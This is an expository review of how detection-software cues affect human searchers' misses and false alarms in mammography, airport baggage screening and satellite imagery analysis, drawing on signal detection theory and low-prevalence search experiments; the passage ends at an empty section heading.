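# Computer-Aided Detection Cues and Missed Targets in Imagery Analysis

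## What a detection cue is and how its errors are counted

Computer-aided detection software searches images for possible targets and marks them for a person to check. The mark, or cue, may be a box, a colour or a short message. Radiologists use the software to look for cancers in mammograms (X-ray images of the breast), airport screeners to look for explosives in bags, and imagery analysts to look for objects such as aircraft, vehicles and military sites in aerial and satellite pictures. In all of these settings, the software sometimes marks harmless things and leaves real targets unmarked, and the person checking the images may or may not correct these errors.

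In *Rapid broad area search and detection of Chinese surface-to-air missile sites*, Marcum, Davis and colleagues (2017) trained a neural network to recognise missile sites and ran it on satellite imagery of about 88,600 square kilometres of land along the coast of southeastern China. A second program grouped neighbouring detections into 2,079 candidate sites and ranked them. For each candidate, a reviewer saw a piece of ground 1,280 metres across with a box around the candidate on the left of the screen and a closer view on the right, then pressed one key to accept it or another to reject it. Four novices finished the list in about 42 minutes on average, or a little over a second per candidate. Three students with several hundred hours' experience of satellite imagery had searched the same region without the software, which took them about 60 hours each.

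The region held 16 missile sites, and 15 of them were on the list. Six people reviewed the list (the four novices and two more experienced reviewers), and five of them accepted at least 14 of the 15 sites. Together, the six wrongly accepted only three candidates. They all missed the sixteenth site because it was not on the list. The network had detected it with 99.999% confidence, but in only one image square, and the grouping program discarded isolated detections. All three students who searched without the software found that site. Overall accuracy was nearly the same with and without the software, so the average does not show this loss.

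One site is only anecdotal evidence, and the reviewers there could not look outside the boxes. In most experiments on cues, the person sees the whole image and could in principle find targets the software missed. It is harder to know whether people still do so when cues are present.

Most of the evidence on detection cues comes from radiology and baggage screening, where the task has much in common with imagery analysis. In *Computer Aided Detection*, a handbook chapter on mammography software, Alberdi, Povyakalo and colleagues compare breast screening with watching a radar display for aircraft on a collision course. In both, a person looks for an important pattern in a complex picture, and both misses and false alarms have bad consequences. Targets are also rare. Fewer than 1% of screening mammograms show a cancer, real bombs almost never turn up in cabin bags, and the Chinese search area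 had one missile site per 5,500 square kilometres. Evans, Birdwell and Wolfe (2013), in *If You Don't Find It Often, You Often Don't Find It*, found with mammograms that rarity by itself makes even experts at work miss more. *The message matters*, a 2024 study of cue wording, cites an estimate that initial screening misses 20–40% of breast cancers.

The jobs also differ in ways that affect how well a result from one applies to another. Many airports give a screener 15 seconds per bag, whereas a search of a large region can take days. A bag or a breast usually contains at most one target, while an overhead scene can contain many. Airport detection software marks only explosives, so an unmarked bag may still hold a gun or a knife. The largest difference may be how people learn of their mistakes. Airport staff can open a suspicious bag on the spot, and a missed cancer may show up at a later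 scan or through symptoms, but imagery analysts seldom get such feedback. Even researchers' answer keys can be incomplete. Marcum and colleagues began with 14 known sites in their search area, and the students who searched by eye found two more.

### The states of a cued image

Detection software can produce five outcomes. It can mark the target, mark the wrong place, or mark nothing in an image that contains a target, and it can mark something or nothing in an image that does not. *The optimal use of computer aided detection to find low prevalence cancers* (Kunar, 2022) included all five in one experiment. Student volunteers searched 1,000 mammograms in each condition, and 100 of the images contained a cancer.

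| State | Target in the image? | What the software marks | Images per 1,000 in Kunar's experiment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct cue | Yes | The target | 60 |
| Miscue | Yes | Only a non-target elsewhere in the image | 20 |
| Silence with a target present | Yes | Nothing | 20 |
| False alarm | No | A non-target | 225 |
| Correct silence | No | Nothing | 675 |

An uncued target is any real target without a mark on it, so Kunar's set has 40 of them, 20 in miscued images and 20 in silent ones. A miscue draws the searcher's eye to the wrong place, and after rejecting it the searcher may feel that the image is finished. In a silent image, the searcher may take the absence of a mark as a sign that the image is clear.

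*The use of Computer Aided Detection tools in screening mammography* (Alberdi, Povyakalo and colleagues, 2005) makes the same distinction between "incorrectly marked" and "unmarked" cancers. It counts a cancer as correctly marked if any prompt falls on it, even when other prompts on the same mammogram are false. In one study, the software it examined placed about two prompts on the average case, so a correct cue can appear alongside a false one. When an image contains several targets, the states have to apply to each target separately, because the software may mark one and leave another unmarked.

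### Hit rate, false alarm rate, d′ and criterion

The hit rate, which medical papers call sensitivity, is the share of real targets that an observer reports. The false alarm rate is the share of target-free images or places that the observer reports as containing a target. Both measures apply to the software, the person, and the two working together.

The hit rate and the false alarm rate both depend on choices about counting. In Kunar's set, the software has a hit rate of 60% if a hit requires a mark on the cancer, and 80% if any mark on a cancer image counts. Calculating the false alarm rate requires a count of target-free items, which is easy for bags but awkward for land. If an analyst divides a region into tiles half as wide, the number of empty tiles roughly quadruples, and the false alarm rate falls even though nobody's performance has changed. Marcum and colleagues avoided this problem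 by reporting the hit rate and the share of reported sites that were real, neither of which requires counting empty places.

Suppose one program has a hit rate of 80% and a false alarm rate of 10%, and another has 90% and 20%. The second finds more targets, but it may be better at distinguishing them or may only mark more readily. Signal detection theory, a statistical account of decisions under uncertainty, separates these two possibilities. It assumes that every image gives the observer some evidence for a target. Images with a target give more on average than images without one, but the two ranges overlap. In the simplest version, the evidence in each group follows a bell curve of the same width. The observer sets a cut-off and reports a target whenever the evidence exceeds it.

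Discriminability, d′ (pronounced "d-prime"), is the distance between the peaks of the two curves in standard deviations. The criterion, c, is the position of the cut-off relative to the midpoint between the peaks. Stanislaw and Todorov (1999), in *Calculation of signal detection theory measures*, give a guide to the formulae, which in this simplest version are:

d′ = z(hit rate) − z(false alarm rate)

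c = −½ × [z(hit rate) + z(false alarm rate)]

The function z converts a percentage into a position on the standard bell curve, so that z(50%) is 0 and z(84%) is about 1. For the first program, z(80%) = 0.84 and z(10%) = −1.28, so d′ = 0.84 + 1.28 = 2.12 and c = −½ × (0.84 − 1.28) = 0.22. For the second program, d′ is also 2.12, but c is −0.22. The two programs therefore tell targets from non-targets equally well, but the second marks a location on less evidence.

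The same calculation applies to people. If cues raise a searcher's hit rate, the searcher may have become better at telling targets from clutter (a higher d′) or just more willing to report one (a lower criterion). In the second case, false alarms rise as well. Because z has no finite value at 0% or 100%, researchers have to adjust such scores before calculating d′. These scores are common when a study contains only a few uncued targets per person.

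### Why most cues are wrong when targets are rare

A hit rate of 80% and a false alarm rate of 10% are realistic. Huegli, Merks and Schwaninger (2022), in *Benefits of Decision Support Systems in Relation to Task Difficulty*, give hit rates of 75–90% and false alarm rates of 6–20% for modern cabin-bag explosives detectors.

Such software might screen 10,000 images, of which 100 contain a target. For simplicity, this example assumes that it never marks the wrong place on a target image. It marks 80 of the 100 targets and misses the other 20. It also marks 10% of the 9,900 target-free images, which makes 990 false alarms. Of the 1,070 marked images the analyst receives, only 80 (about 7.5%) contain a target. This share is the positive predictive value. Of the 8,930 unmarked images, 20 (about 0.2%) contain a target.

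Both results follow from prevalence, the share of images that contain a target. In the table, the software stays the same and only the prevalence changes.

| Prevalence | Correct cues per 10,000 images | False alarms per 10,000 images | Positive predictive value | Unmarked images that hold a target |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 4,000 | 500 | 89% | 18% |
| 10% | 800 | 900 | 47% | 2.4% |
| 1% | 80 | 990 | 7.5% | 0.2% |
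| 0.1% | 8 | 999 | 0.8% | 0.02% |

When half the test images contain a target, a mark is nearly always right and an unmarked image is quite likely to contain a missed target. When only 1% do, most marks are wrong and an unmarked image rarely contains a target. Overall accuracy does not help here, because at 1% prevalence the software is right on 89.9% of the images, while a program that never marked anything would be right on 99%.

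Researchers usually raise the prevalence of targets in experiments to get enough of them, which also raises the share of cues that are correct. In Kunar's set, 60 of 305 cues were correct, or 20%. Huegli and colleagues gave airport screeners 46 alarms, of which 12 were correct, or 26%. On the Chinese missile list, 15 of 2,079 were correct, or less than 1%, and *Modern Breast Cancer Detection*, a 2009 review, cites a study in which radiologists rejected 97.4% of the software's marks. People in experiments thus often have better reason to follow a cue than people at work do.

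### Compliance and reliance

A person can trust the software's marks but not the absence of marks, or the reverse. Meyer, in *Conceptual issues in the study of dynamic hazard warnings*, therefore distinguishes two responses to a warning system. Compliance is acting on an alarm. Reliance is treating an image or area as clear when the software gives no alarm.

In the example with 100 targets in 10,000 images, an analyst who complied with every alarm and always relied on the absence of an alarm would reproduce the software's output, with 80 hits, 20 misses and 990 false alarms. An analyst who relied fully but checked each alarm could remove many of the false alarms but would still miss the 20 unmarked targets. To find any of those, the analyst would have to search the 8,930 unmarked images, which contain roughly one target per 450 images.

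Experience can weaken compliance and strengthen reliance. Somebody who works through the marked images meets about 12 false alarms for every correct cue, and may start to dismiss true alarms along with the false ones, which is called the cry-wolf effect. The software is almost always right when it marks nothing, so people learn to trust the absence of a cue. Huegli and colleagues expect both habits at airport checkpoints for this reason. Weak compliance leads people to miss targets that the software found, and strong reliance leads them to miss targets that it did not find. Alberdi and colleagues' handbook chapter calls the second kind of miss an error of omission, while an error of commission is accepting a false alarm because the software raised it.

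Huegli and colleagues define compliance as the share of alarmed images on which the screener reports a target, and reliance as the share of unalarmed images on which the screener reports none. A perfect screener in their experiment would have reported the 12 real bombs among the 46 alarmed images and cleared the rest, for a compliance of 26%. High compliance therefore does not necessarily mean good performance, and the figure is informative only when split between correct cues and false alarms, which Huegli and colleagues also report. Someone who ignored the software would still report some alarmed images and clear most unalarmed ones, so separating the software's influence from the searcher's own judgement requires a comparison with the same task without cues.

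### Who took part in the studies

Laboratory experiments mostly use students. Kunar's volunteers had no training in reading mammograms, and in place of real software, the experimenter put red boxes in advance on images with pasted-in cancers. With this method, the researcher knows where every target is, decides how often the cues fail, and can collect a thousand answers per person. But it relies on the assumption, which Kunar states openly, that experts and novices search using the same underlying visual processes.

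Other researchers give test sets to professionals. In the British mammography trial that Alberdi and colleagues reanalysed in 2005, 50 experienced readers judged 180 cases with and without a commercial program's marks. Huegli and colleagues analysed data from 98 working airport screeners. These participants are skilled, but they know they are being tested, and targets are far more common than in real work. A third of the mammography cases, for example, were cancers. Test sets can also contain very few uncued targets, and each airport screener who worked with the software saw only four unmarked bombs.

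Studies of professionals at work avoid the artificial setting but give up much of the experimental control. Kunar points out that nobody knows at the time which cancers a radiologist has missed, that ethics restrict what researchers may change in a patient's care, and that one trial took more than seven years to collect its data. Evans and colleagues partly got around these problems by slipping 50 cancer cases and 50 normal ones into a hospital's ordinary workload over nine months.

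In studies of overhead imagery, it is useful to check who the "analysts" were. Marcum and colleagues state that they use the word for anyone who did the searching. Their four novices were three undergraduates and a recent graduate. Their two "experts" were the paper's second author and an undergraduate who had analysed satellite imagery during military service.

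## Theory: what a good searcher should make of a cue and of its absence

An unmarked image is less likely to contain a target than an image picked at random. A searcher who knows how good the software is should therefore treat the absence of a cue as evidence, and Bayes' rule gives its strength. Let p be the prevalence of targets, h the software's hit rate and f its false alarm rate. Of all images, a share p(1−h) contain a target but no mark, and a share (1−p)(1−f) contain neither. The chance that an unmarked image contains a target is therefore:

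p(1−h) / [p(1−h) + (1−p)(1−f)]

For the software in the earlier example, with a hit rate (h) of 80% and a false alarm rate (f) of 10%, this gives the 2.4% already shown for a prevalence of 10%. The rule is simpler in odds. The absence of a cue multiplies the odds of a target by (1−h)/(1−f), which is about 0.22 here, and a cue multiplies them by h/f, which is 8.

Miscued images, in which the software marks only a wrong place, need a different calculation. If m is the share of target images that are miscued, the chance that a target lies elsewhere after the searcher has correctly rejected the mark is pm / [pm + (1−p)f]. In *Framing the fallibility of Computer-Aided Detection aids cancer detection* (Kunar and Watson, 2023), untrained volunteers searched 400 mammograms, half of which contained a pasted-in lump. There was a lump in 40 of the 190 images without a mark (21%), but in 40 of the 90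 images in which the only mark was wrong (44%). A searcher who had correctly rejected a mark therefore had nearly as much reason to keep looking as one without any software, for whom the chance was 50%. This makes extra misses in miscued images hard to defend as a sensible use of the software.

### Why a good searcher misses more uncued targets

If silence makes a target less likely, the searcher should want stronger evidence before reporting one. Meyer and Kuchar (2020), in *Maximal benefits and possible detrimental effects of binary decision aids*, give the ideal criterion. They express it as β, the number of times likelier the evidence must be with a target than without one before the searcher reports a target:

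After silence: β = U × (1−p)/p × (1−f)/(1−h)

After a cue: β = U × (1−p)/p × f/h

U is the seriousness of a false alarm relative to that of a miss. The criterion c is the natural logarithm of β divided by the searcher's d′. The table applies this to a searcher with a d′ of 2 who uses the same software. For simplicity, half of the images contain a target, misses and false alarms are equally serious, and the searcher and the software make errors independently.

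| | Without software | After silence | After a cue | Overall with software |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ideal criterion c | 0 | 0.75 | −1.04 | – |
| Hit rate | 84% | 60% | 98% | 90% |
| False alarm rate | 16% | 4% | 52% | 9% |

This searcher makes the best possible use of the software, finds more targets in total and raises fewer false alarms, but detection of uncued targets falls by 24 percentage points. A rise in missed uncued targets therefore does not by itself prove that people are misusing the cues.

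Researchers often attribute such misses to complacency. *Effects of incorrect computer-aided detection (CAD) output on human decision-making in mammography* (Alberdi, Povyakalo and colleagues, 2004) found that readers who saw the software's marks missed more unmarked cancers than similar readers who did not, and suggested complacency as one explanation. But the paper also accepted that it may be rational to treat the absence of marks as a sign that an image is normal. The handbook chapter by Alberdi and colleagues adds that asking readers to ignore the absence of marks could make their decisions worse, because with good software it is real evidence.

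The false alarm rate in unmarked images is one kind of evidence that could separate sensible use of cues from over-reliance. If people have only raised their criterion, hits and false alarms both fall and d′ stays the same, as in the table, where it is 2 in every column except the last. If they have stopped searching properly, d′ in the unmarked images falls too. Even a less thorough search can be reasonable when time is short and the minutes saved go to more promising images.

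To measure trust in the software, Meyer and Kuchar divide the actual difference between a person's criteria after a cue and after silence by the ideal difference. A ratio above 1 means too much trust, and a ratio below 1 means too little. The ideal difference in the logarithm of β depends only on the software's hit rate and false alarm rate, so researchers can calculate it without knowing how bad each kind of error is. They do need to know this to judge the criterion itself. At 1% prevalence, if a miss and a false alarm are equally bad, the ideal β after silence is about 446, so the searcher should report almost nothing. If a miss is 100 times as bad as a false alarm, the ideal β is about 4.5.

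Finally, researchers can change what people know about the software. Kunar and Watson gave some volunteers a strong warning that the marks could mislead them. When half the images contained a lump, the warning reduced both false alarms and misses in miscued images, and people still benefited from correct cues. People who were already making the best use of the cues could not have achieved all this without searching harder, so at least some of the original misses look like over-reliance. When only 10% of images contained a lump, the warning reduced false alarms but not misses. When lumps are rarer, one is less likely to be present after a person rejects a mark, so giving up is more reasonable. But rarity also increases misses without any software, so this result fits both explanations.

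### The break-even condition

Even ideal use of silence loses some uncued targets, so cues raise the total number of hits only if people find enough extra cued ones. *Calculating Optimal d′ for Aided Conditions*, an online supplement to a study of diagnostic aids, writes the hit rate with software as a mixture. A share h of targets have a cue and a share 1−h do not, and people have a separate hit rate for each group. Subtracting the hit rates for the same two groups of targets without software gives:

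Change in total hit rate = h × (gain on cued targets) − (1−h) × (loss on uncued targets)

The change is positive only if h is greater than loss / (gain + loss). Suppose people find 10 points more of the cued targets and 25 points fewer of the uncued ones. The software's hit rate, h, must then exceed 25/35, or about 71%. Out of 100 targets, software that marks 80 adds 8 hits and loses 5, while software that marks 60 adds 6 and loses 10. Only marks on the target itself should count toward h.

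This condition does not depend on prevalence or false alarms. Software can therefore raise the number of hits and still not be worth using, if people spend too much time checking its false alarms or accept too many of them as targets.

The gain and the loss also change with the software and the task. People who already find 95% of the marked targets on their own can gain at most 5 points, and with a loss of 25 points the software would need a hit rate above 83% to improve detection overall. Better software may also increase the loss, since people have more reason to rely on it. It is therefore risky to apply the gain and loss from one experiment to a program with a different hit rate. Alberdi and colleagues recommend estimating the effect separately for different kinds of image and reader, then weighting each by how often it occurs. When they reanalysed the British mammography trial, they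 found that the average effect was close to zero because gains for some groups had cancelled out losses for others.

### Shared difficulty

The loss on uncued targets is easy to overestimate. Software and people both tend to miss faint, small or partly hidden targets, so a study that only compares people's hit rates on cued and uncued targets will find a gap even when the cues have no effect.

Suppose that 70 of 100 targets are easy and 30 are hard. People without software find 90% of the easy ones and 50% of the hard ones. The software marks 90% of the easy ones and 40% of the hard ones, which makes 75 marked targets and 25 unmarked ones. The marked targets are mostly easy and the unmarked ones mostly hard, so people find 84% of the marked targets and 61% of the unmarked ones even without seeing the marks. An experimenter who showed people the marks and compared the two groups could mistake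 this gap of more than 20 points for harm caused by cueing.

To isolate the effect of cues, a study must have comparable people search for the same targets with and without them. Researchers can assign people to two groups at random, or have the same people search the images twice, in a balanced order and with enough time in between to forget them. Alberdi and colleagues' 2004 study showed both groups the same mammograms but did not assign the readers at random, so it did not fully ensure that the groups were comparable.

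Shared difficulty also reduces the benefit of cues. In the example, people without software miss 22 targets. If the software and the people err independently within each group, the software marks only about 12 of those 22, or 56%, although it marks 75% of all targets. The handbook chapter therefore suggests tuning software to the cases that people tend to miss, even if its average hit rate does not improve. Finding more of the easy targets would raise the software's score but give people little help.

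The difficulty of a target also affects how much a searcher should infer from the absence of a cue. With a false alarm rate of 10%, the absence of a cue in this example divides the odds of an easy target by 9 but the odds of a hard one by only 1.5. A searcher who knows only the software's average hit rate will therefore give the absence of a cue too much weight for hard targets, where people most need help. Experience may not correct this because, according to the handbook chapter, readers most easily learn to recognise the software's failures on cases where their own judgement is reliable.

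### The best possible combination

*Systems with Human Monitors* (Sorkin and Woods, 1985) used signal detection theory to analyse a person working with an automatic alarm, as in a cockpit or a power station. Both are imperfect detectors, and the person makes the final decision using the alarm and their own observations. The paper concluded that the best setting for an alarm working alone is not always the best for one that supports a person.

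Meyer and Kuchar calculated how good such a pair can be. If the software passes on its full evidence, and its errors are independent of the person's, the best possible d′ is the square root of the sum of the two squared d′ values. A mark that is simply present or absent carries less information, and the best possible d′ is then approximately:

√(d′(person)² + d′(software)² − 0.3 × d′(person) × d′(software))

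Two detectors that each have a d′ of 1 can together reach about 1.3. If the person has a d′ of 1 and the software has 0.5, the limit is about 1.08, so the software adds very little. If the software has 2 instead, the limit is about 2.06, and the person adds very little. Misplaced trust can also do more harm when abilities are unequal. People who trust weak software too much can do worse than they would alone, and people who trust strong software too little can make the pair worse than the software alone. All of these limits are lower when the person and the software find the same images difficult, because they then provide partly the same information.

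Bartlett and McCarley (2017), in *Benchmarking Aided Decision Making in a Signal Detection Task*, tested how close people come to the limit. In three experiments, 113 people recruited at an Australian university judged whether images made of random blue and orange dots contained more blue or more orange. Each dot had a 52% chance of being the dominant colour. Each person judged 100 images alone and 100 with a computer aid that was right 93% of the time (a d′ of 3). The researchers told participants how reliable the aid was and gave them feedback after every answer. In two of the experiments, the aid also showed a number indicating how strong its evidence was.

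The researchers treated orange as the target and compared people's results with seven strategies for combining two judgements. In the table, a positive figure means the strategy would have produced a higher d′ than people achieved.

| Strategy | Rule | Predicted d′ minus actual d′ |
|---|---|---|
| Optimal weighting | Average the evidence, giving the better detector more weight | +1.00 |
| Uniform weighting | Average the evidence with equal weights | +0.92 |
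| Optimal contingent criterion | Shift one's own criterion by the ideal amount after each answer from the aid | +0.69 |
| No/no | Answer "no target" only if both detectors do | +0.46 |
| Best decides | Always use the better detector's answer | +0.29 |
| Probability matching | When the two disagree, follow the aid 93% of the time | +0.11 |
| Coin flip | When the two disagree, choose at random | −0.27 |

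The aid raised people's d′ by 0.54, far less than it could have. With its help they were correct about 90% of the time, so most would have done better to copy its answers. They also seem to have ignored the numbers, since they did equally well without them.

After the aid answered "no", people's average criterion was 0.60, and the ideal was 1.19. After "yes", it was −0.54, and the ideal was −1.19. People shifted in the right direction, but only about half as far as they should have. A model in which people defer to the aid on a random share of disagreements fitted the data about equally well. Bartlett and McCarley prefer the small-shift explanation because the other model requires people to differ greatly in how often they defer.

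These people gave a negative answer too little weight, the opposite of over-reliance. Later experiments suggest the same. In *Measuring the Efficiency of Automation-Aided Performance in a Simulated Baggage Screening Task* (2021), people searched X-ray images of bags for knives, helped by text messages from a 93%-reliable aid, and their results came closest to those of the coin-flip strategy. *Ironic efficiency in automation-aided signal detection* (2020) found that people used an aid little better than chance almost ideally, but used highly reliable aids very inefficiently. *Leaving money on the table* (2025), with 127 participants, found the largest shortfalls with the most reliable aid and the hardest task.

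In the earlier experiments that Meyer and Kuchar reviewed, people usually gave too little weight to good aids but too much to worthless ones. In one experiment, people listened for a sound with a visual cue to help them. When the cue was highly reliable, they seemed to pay less attention to the sound, even though the sound was still the better source of information. People can therefore underuse an aid's answers on most tasks and still look or listen less carefully when the aid is good enough.

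### Targets never looked at and targets dismissed

The dot images required almost no search, because the evidence filled the whole picture. In a satellite image or a mammogram, a person can miss a target by never looking at it (a search error) or by looking at it and deciding that it is something else (a decision error).

The hit rate is the chance of looking at a target multiplied by the chance of reporting it after looking. If both are 90%, the hit rate is 81%. If the absence of a cue makes people stop early, so that they look at only 70% of targets, the hit rate falls to 63%. It also falls to 63% if they still look at 90% of targets but report only 70% of those. More time or a systematic search pattern could help in the first case. In the second, the person needs a closer view or a better way to judge ambiguous objects. Researchers cannot tell the two cases apart from hits and misses alone,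 so they also need to know where people looked.

Alberdi and colleagues suggested in 2004 that the absence of a mark may have caused both kinds of error among mammogram readers. Some may have ended their search early, and others may have seen an ambiguous sign and taken the missing mark as reassurance. A mark can also stop a reader from dismissing a sign. The handbook chapter quotes a reader who said of one marked case that "without the prompt I'd probably let it go".

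The chapter also describes a subtler decision error. A reader who knows that the software's marks will appear later may dismiss a doubtful sign at the first look, expecting the software to mark it if it matters. If no mark appears, the reader has no finding to withdraw. Some instructions forbid readers to withdraw a finding because the software did not mark it. This rule can stop a reader from dismissing a sign after seeing that it is unmarked, but not from dismissing it earlier or ending the search too soon.

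## Laboratory searches for rare targets with wrong or missing cues

People also stop searching too early, or look at a target and dismiss it, when they have no software. Both errors become more common when targets are rare, so an experiment on cues has to separate their effect from that of rarity. Wolfe, Horowitz and Kenner (2005), in *Rare items often missed in visual searches*, asked volunteers to find a tool in grey pictures of overlapping, semi-transparent objects. Kunar reports that the volunteers missed 7% of the tools when half of the pictures contained one, 16% when 10% did, and 30% when 1% did. Psychologists call this rise in misses the low-prevalence effect.

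### Why people miss rare targets

Wolfe and Van Wert proposed the best-known explanation, the multiple-decision model, in 2010. In this model, a searcher decides whether each inspected object is a target and when to stop searching. When targets are rare, the searcher wants stronger evidence before calling an object a target (a stricter criterion) and gives up sooner (a lower quitting threshold). Both changes usually help, because "no target" is nearly always the right answer.

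Kunar, Watson and colleagues (2017), in *Low Prevalence Search for Cancers in Mammograms*, review the evidence that people adopt a stricter criterion and quit searching sooner when targets are rare. When Wolfe and colleagues made targets rarer in a 2007 study, people's d′ stayed the same but their criterion became stricter. Rich and colleagues recorded eye movements in 2008 and found that people who missed a rare target had usually stopped before looking at it. Early stopping is compatible with a steady d′ because people who stop early also see fewer objects they could mistake for a target, which can partly offset the effect of the misses on d′. Peltier and Becker (2016) found both earlier quitting and more failures to identify a target. The quitting threshold may matter less when the display keeps changing. *Activation thresholds, not quitting thresholds, account for the low prevalence effect*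 (2024) attributes the effect in such searches to how strongly an object must stand out before people attend to it.

Fleck and Mitroff (2007), in *Rare targets are rarely missed in correctable search*, proposed a simpler cause. People who almost always answer "absent" get quick at it, and sometimes press the key even though they have seen the target. When Fleck and Mitroff let people correct their answers, many of the misses disappeared.

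Kunar and colleagues tested whether slips of the finger explain missed rare targets by letting 24 volunteers correct each answer during the next image. In one task, the volunteers looked for one particular cancer that the researchers had pasted into normal mammograms. In another, they looked for a letter T among Ls. When 2% of the mammograms contained the cancer, corrections cut misses from 18.5% to 10.2%. When half of them did, corrections cut misses from 1.8% to 0.7%. With letters, corrections cut misses of rare targets from 39.8% to 32.1%, still about twice the 15.4% for frequent ones. Slips of the finger explain almost half of the missed rare cancers and about a fifth of the missed rare letters, but rarity still had a large effect in both tasks.

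Slowing people down does not remove the effect either. *Individual differences predict low prevalence visual search performance* (2017) describes seven remedies that Wolfe and colleagues tried, including making people answer more slowly. Only short bursts of frequent targets with feedback helped people find more of the rare targets. The bursts also raised false alarms, as a looser criterion would.

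The multiple-decision model also predicts that people become stricter when targets are rare, so they should raise fewer false alarms. The evidence for this prediction is weaker. Most experiments cannot test it, because people hardly ever raise false alarms when looking for a single, well-defined target. Kunar and colleagues therefore asked another 24 volunteers to look for any of eight masses, four cancerous and four benign. These volunteers raised many more false alarms, but the rate was no lower when masses were rare (13.1%) than when they were frequent (10.8%). Kunar and colleagues suggest that people who look for several targets remember each one less precisely, and so accept more lookalikes however common the targets are.

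### Rare targets in clinics and at airports

The effect appears in radiologists' routine work. Evans and colleagues slipped 50 cancers into a hospital's normal workload, and the 14 radiologists who read the added cases missed 30% of the cancers. None reported noticing that a case did not belong. Six of the 14 later read all the cases in a single session, knowing it was a study, and missed 12%. Of the 15 cancers missed in the clinic, all six radiologists found seven, and at least one radiologist found each of the other eight. The false alarm rate was 20% in the clinic and 27% in the session, a difference that could be due to chance.

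By the earlier formulae, these rates correspond to a criterion about 0.44 stricter and a d′ about 0.42 lower in the clinic. Both figures are rough because there were only 50 cancers, but they suggest that the radiologists were more cautious in the clinic and also searched less effectively. The two settings differed in more than prevalence, and the session always came second. Evans and colleagues doubt that motivation explains the result, since radiologists should try harder when they believe the patients are real. The cases also came with a detection program's marks, and the analysis does not separate marked cancers from unmarked ones, so the absence of a mark may have contributed to some of the misses.

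Other medical studies conflict on the effect, partly because they measure different things. In 2003, Gur and colleagues varied the prevalence of chest abnormalities and found almost no change in accuracy. They measured accuracy by the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, which, like d′, does not depend on where a reader sets the criterion, so misses could have risen without changing the area. As Evans and colleagues point out, a 2008 reanalysis found that readers' confidence ratings had shifted with prevalence, as they would if the criterion had changed.

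*Comparing Breast Screening Protocols* (2016) and *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials* (2026) both cite research that found the low-prevalence effect in US airport security officers. *Individual differences predict low prevalence visual search performance* cites a miss rate as high as 95% for baggage screeners. That figure alone doesn't show how much the rarity of targets contributed to the misses, because measuring this requires a comparison with the same items at a higher prevalence.

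### What cues change when targets are rare

In *Colour and spatial cueing in low-prevalence visual search*, Russell and Kunar (2012) added cues to a search for a T among Ls. The cues marked 60% of the targets, marked the wrong place for another 20% and were missing for the rest. People missed uncued targets more often than cued ones. Drew, Cunningham and Wolfe reported a similar pattern in an eye-tracking study the same year.

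Kunar and colleagues used the same proportions with mammograms. In the low-prevalence condition, 24 volunteers searched 5,000 images over five sessions for one cancer, which appeared in 100 images. The cues were red boxes, which also appeared on 1,170 of the 4,900 images without a cancer. Each box covered more than a third of a typical image. The researchers told the volunteers that the box would probably mark the cancer if there was one, but could be wrong or missing. The same volunteers also searched 200 images, half of which contained the cancer.

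Another 24 volunteers did a harder version of the task with the eight masses, where either 4% or 50% of the images contained a mass. A final group of 24 did only the 50% condition. The table shows the share of cancers missed, excluding benign masses. The figures for searches without software come from the separate groups described earlier.

| Task | Images with a target | No software | Correct cue | Miscue | Silence |
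|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| One cancer | 50% | 0.7% | 0.1% | 2.5% | 1.7% |
| One cancer | 2% | 10.2% | 5.6% | 14.8% | 25.8% |
| Eight masses | 50% | 8.5% | 2.1% | 24.8% | 13.5% |
| Eight masses, final group | 50% | 8.5% | 2.6% | 17.7% | 14.6% |
| Eight masses | 4% | 20.0% | 3.0% | 24.4% | 16.3% |

When people had only one cancer to look for, rarity increased misses even when the box was in the right place. Misses increased most when the software marked nothing. People missed 26% of the rare cancers in those images, about two and a half times the rate without software. The miss rate was 4.6 percentage points higher after a miscue, a difference too small to distinguish from chance in groups of this size. Over all 100 rare cancers, people with cues missed about 11.5% and people without software missed 10.2%, so the gain on the 60 correctly cued cancers did not make up for the loss on the other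 40.

A sensible searcher would accept some of this loss. At 2% prevalence, one unmarked image in 188 contained a cancer. After correctly rejecting a box, a searcher still had about a one in 60 chance of finding a cancer elsewhere in the image, close to the one in 50 chance without software. People had the least reason to search the unmarked images, and they missed the most there. They also gave up sooner, taking an average of 0.67 seconds to clear an unmarked image without a cancer, compared with 0.93 seconds for people without software.

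In the eight-mass task, wrong cues did more harm than missing cues, although the odds again favoured continuing to search after rejecting a box. At 4% prevalence, a mass was about three times as likely to be present after a correctly rejected box as in an image with no cue, and at 50% it was about twice as likely. The misses after wrong cues therefore look more like over-reliance. When masses were rare, missing cues did not clearly increase misses, since people missed 16.3% of the cancers in images with no cue and 20.0% without software. Kunar and colleagues conclude that both wrong and missing cues lead to more misses than having no software, but in this condition only wrong cues did, and the increase of 4.4 points could be due to chance.

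With cues, people doing the eight-mass task missed many targets even when half of the images contained one, so prevalence made little difference to misses. Kunar and colleagues suspected that people had carried over habits from the long low-prevalence sessions, so they had the final group do only the 50% condition. That group also missed many cancers. The researchers suggest that people relied on the cues because comparing each image with eight remembered masses is hard work.

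People using the software also became much more willing to report a mass. At 4% prevalence, they raised false alarms on 47% of the target-free images with a box and 32% of those without one, compared with 13% for people who had no software. Cues cut the overall share of rare cancers missed from 20% to about 10%, but answering "present" so often would have reduced misses by itself.

The miss rate after miscues may also be too low. Volunteers answered only "present" or "absent" and did not have to locate the mass, so anyone who mistook the tissue in a wrong box for a mass scored a hit while overlooking the real one. If people made this mistake as often as they raised false alarms on boxed target-free images, they overlooked about 46% of the miscued rare cancers rather than 24%. The same rough correction gives 24% for images the software left unmarked and 23% for searches done without the software.

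Such accidental hits could also explain why people classified masses less accurately after a miscue. Across both prevalence conditions, people who reported a cancerous mass classified it as cancer 60% of the time after a miscue, compared with 74% when no cue appeared. Kunar and colleagues suggest that people assumed any mass outside the box was benign. Some people may instead have been classifying the tissue inside the box.

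Comparisons between people with and without cues are weaker than comparisons among correct cues, miscues and missing cues, because only the latter involve the same people throughout. Groups can differ a lot. In the 50% condition with eight masses, one group raised false alarms on 46% of the boxed target-free images and the other on 11%. At low prevalence, people with cues also searched five times as many images as people without, so practice or boredom may explain some of the faster answers and extra misses. The comparisons among types of cue also avoid the problem that some cancers are hard for both software and people to detect, because the researchers, not real software, decided which cancers to mark.

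*Cueing Induced Inattentional Blindness* (2024), a doctoral thesis at Flinders University, compared cues with a no-cue condition and found that informative cues impaired the search for uncued targets. A virtual reality version produced the same result. Kunar's group has repeated the basic finding several times. *The message matters* found over-reliance even when text messages replaced boxes. Kunar reduced misses by showing the boxes only after people had searched the image once.

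### What trained students can stand in for

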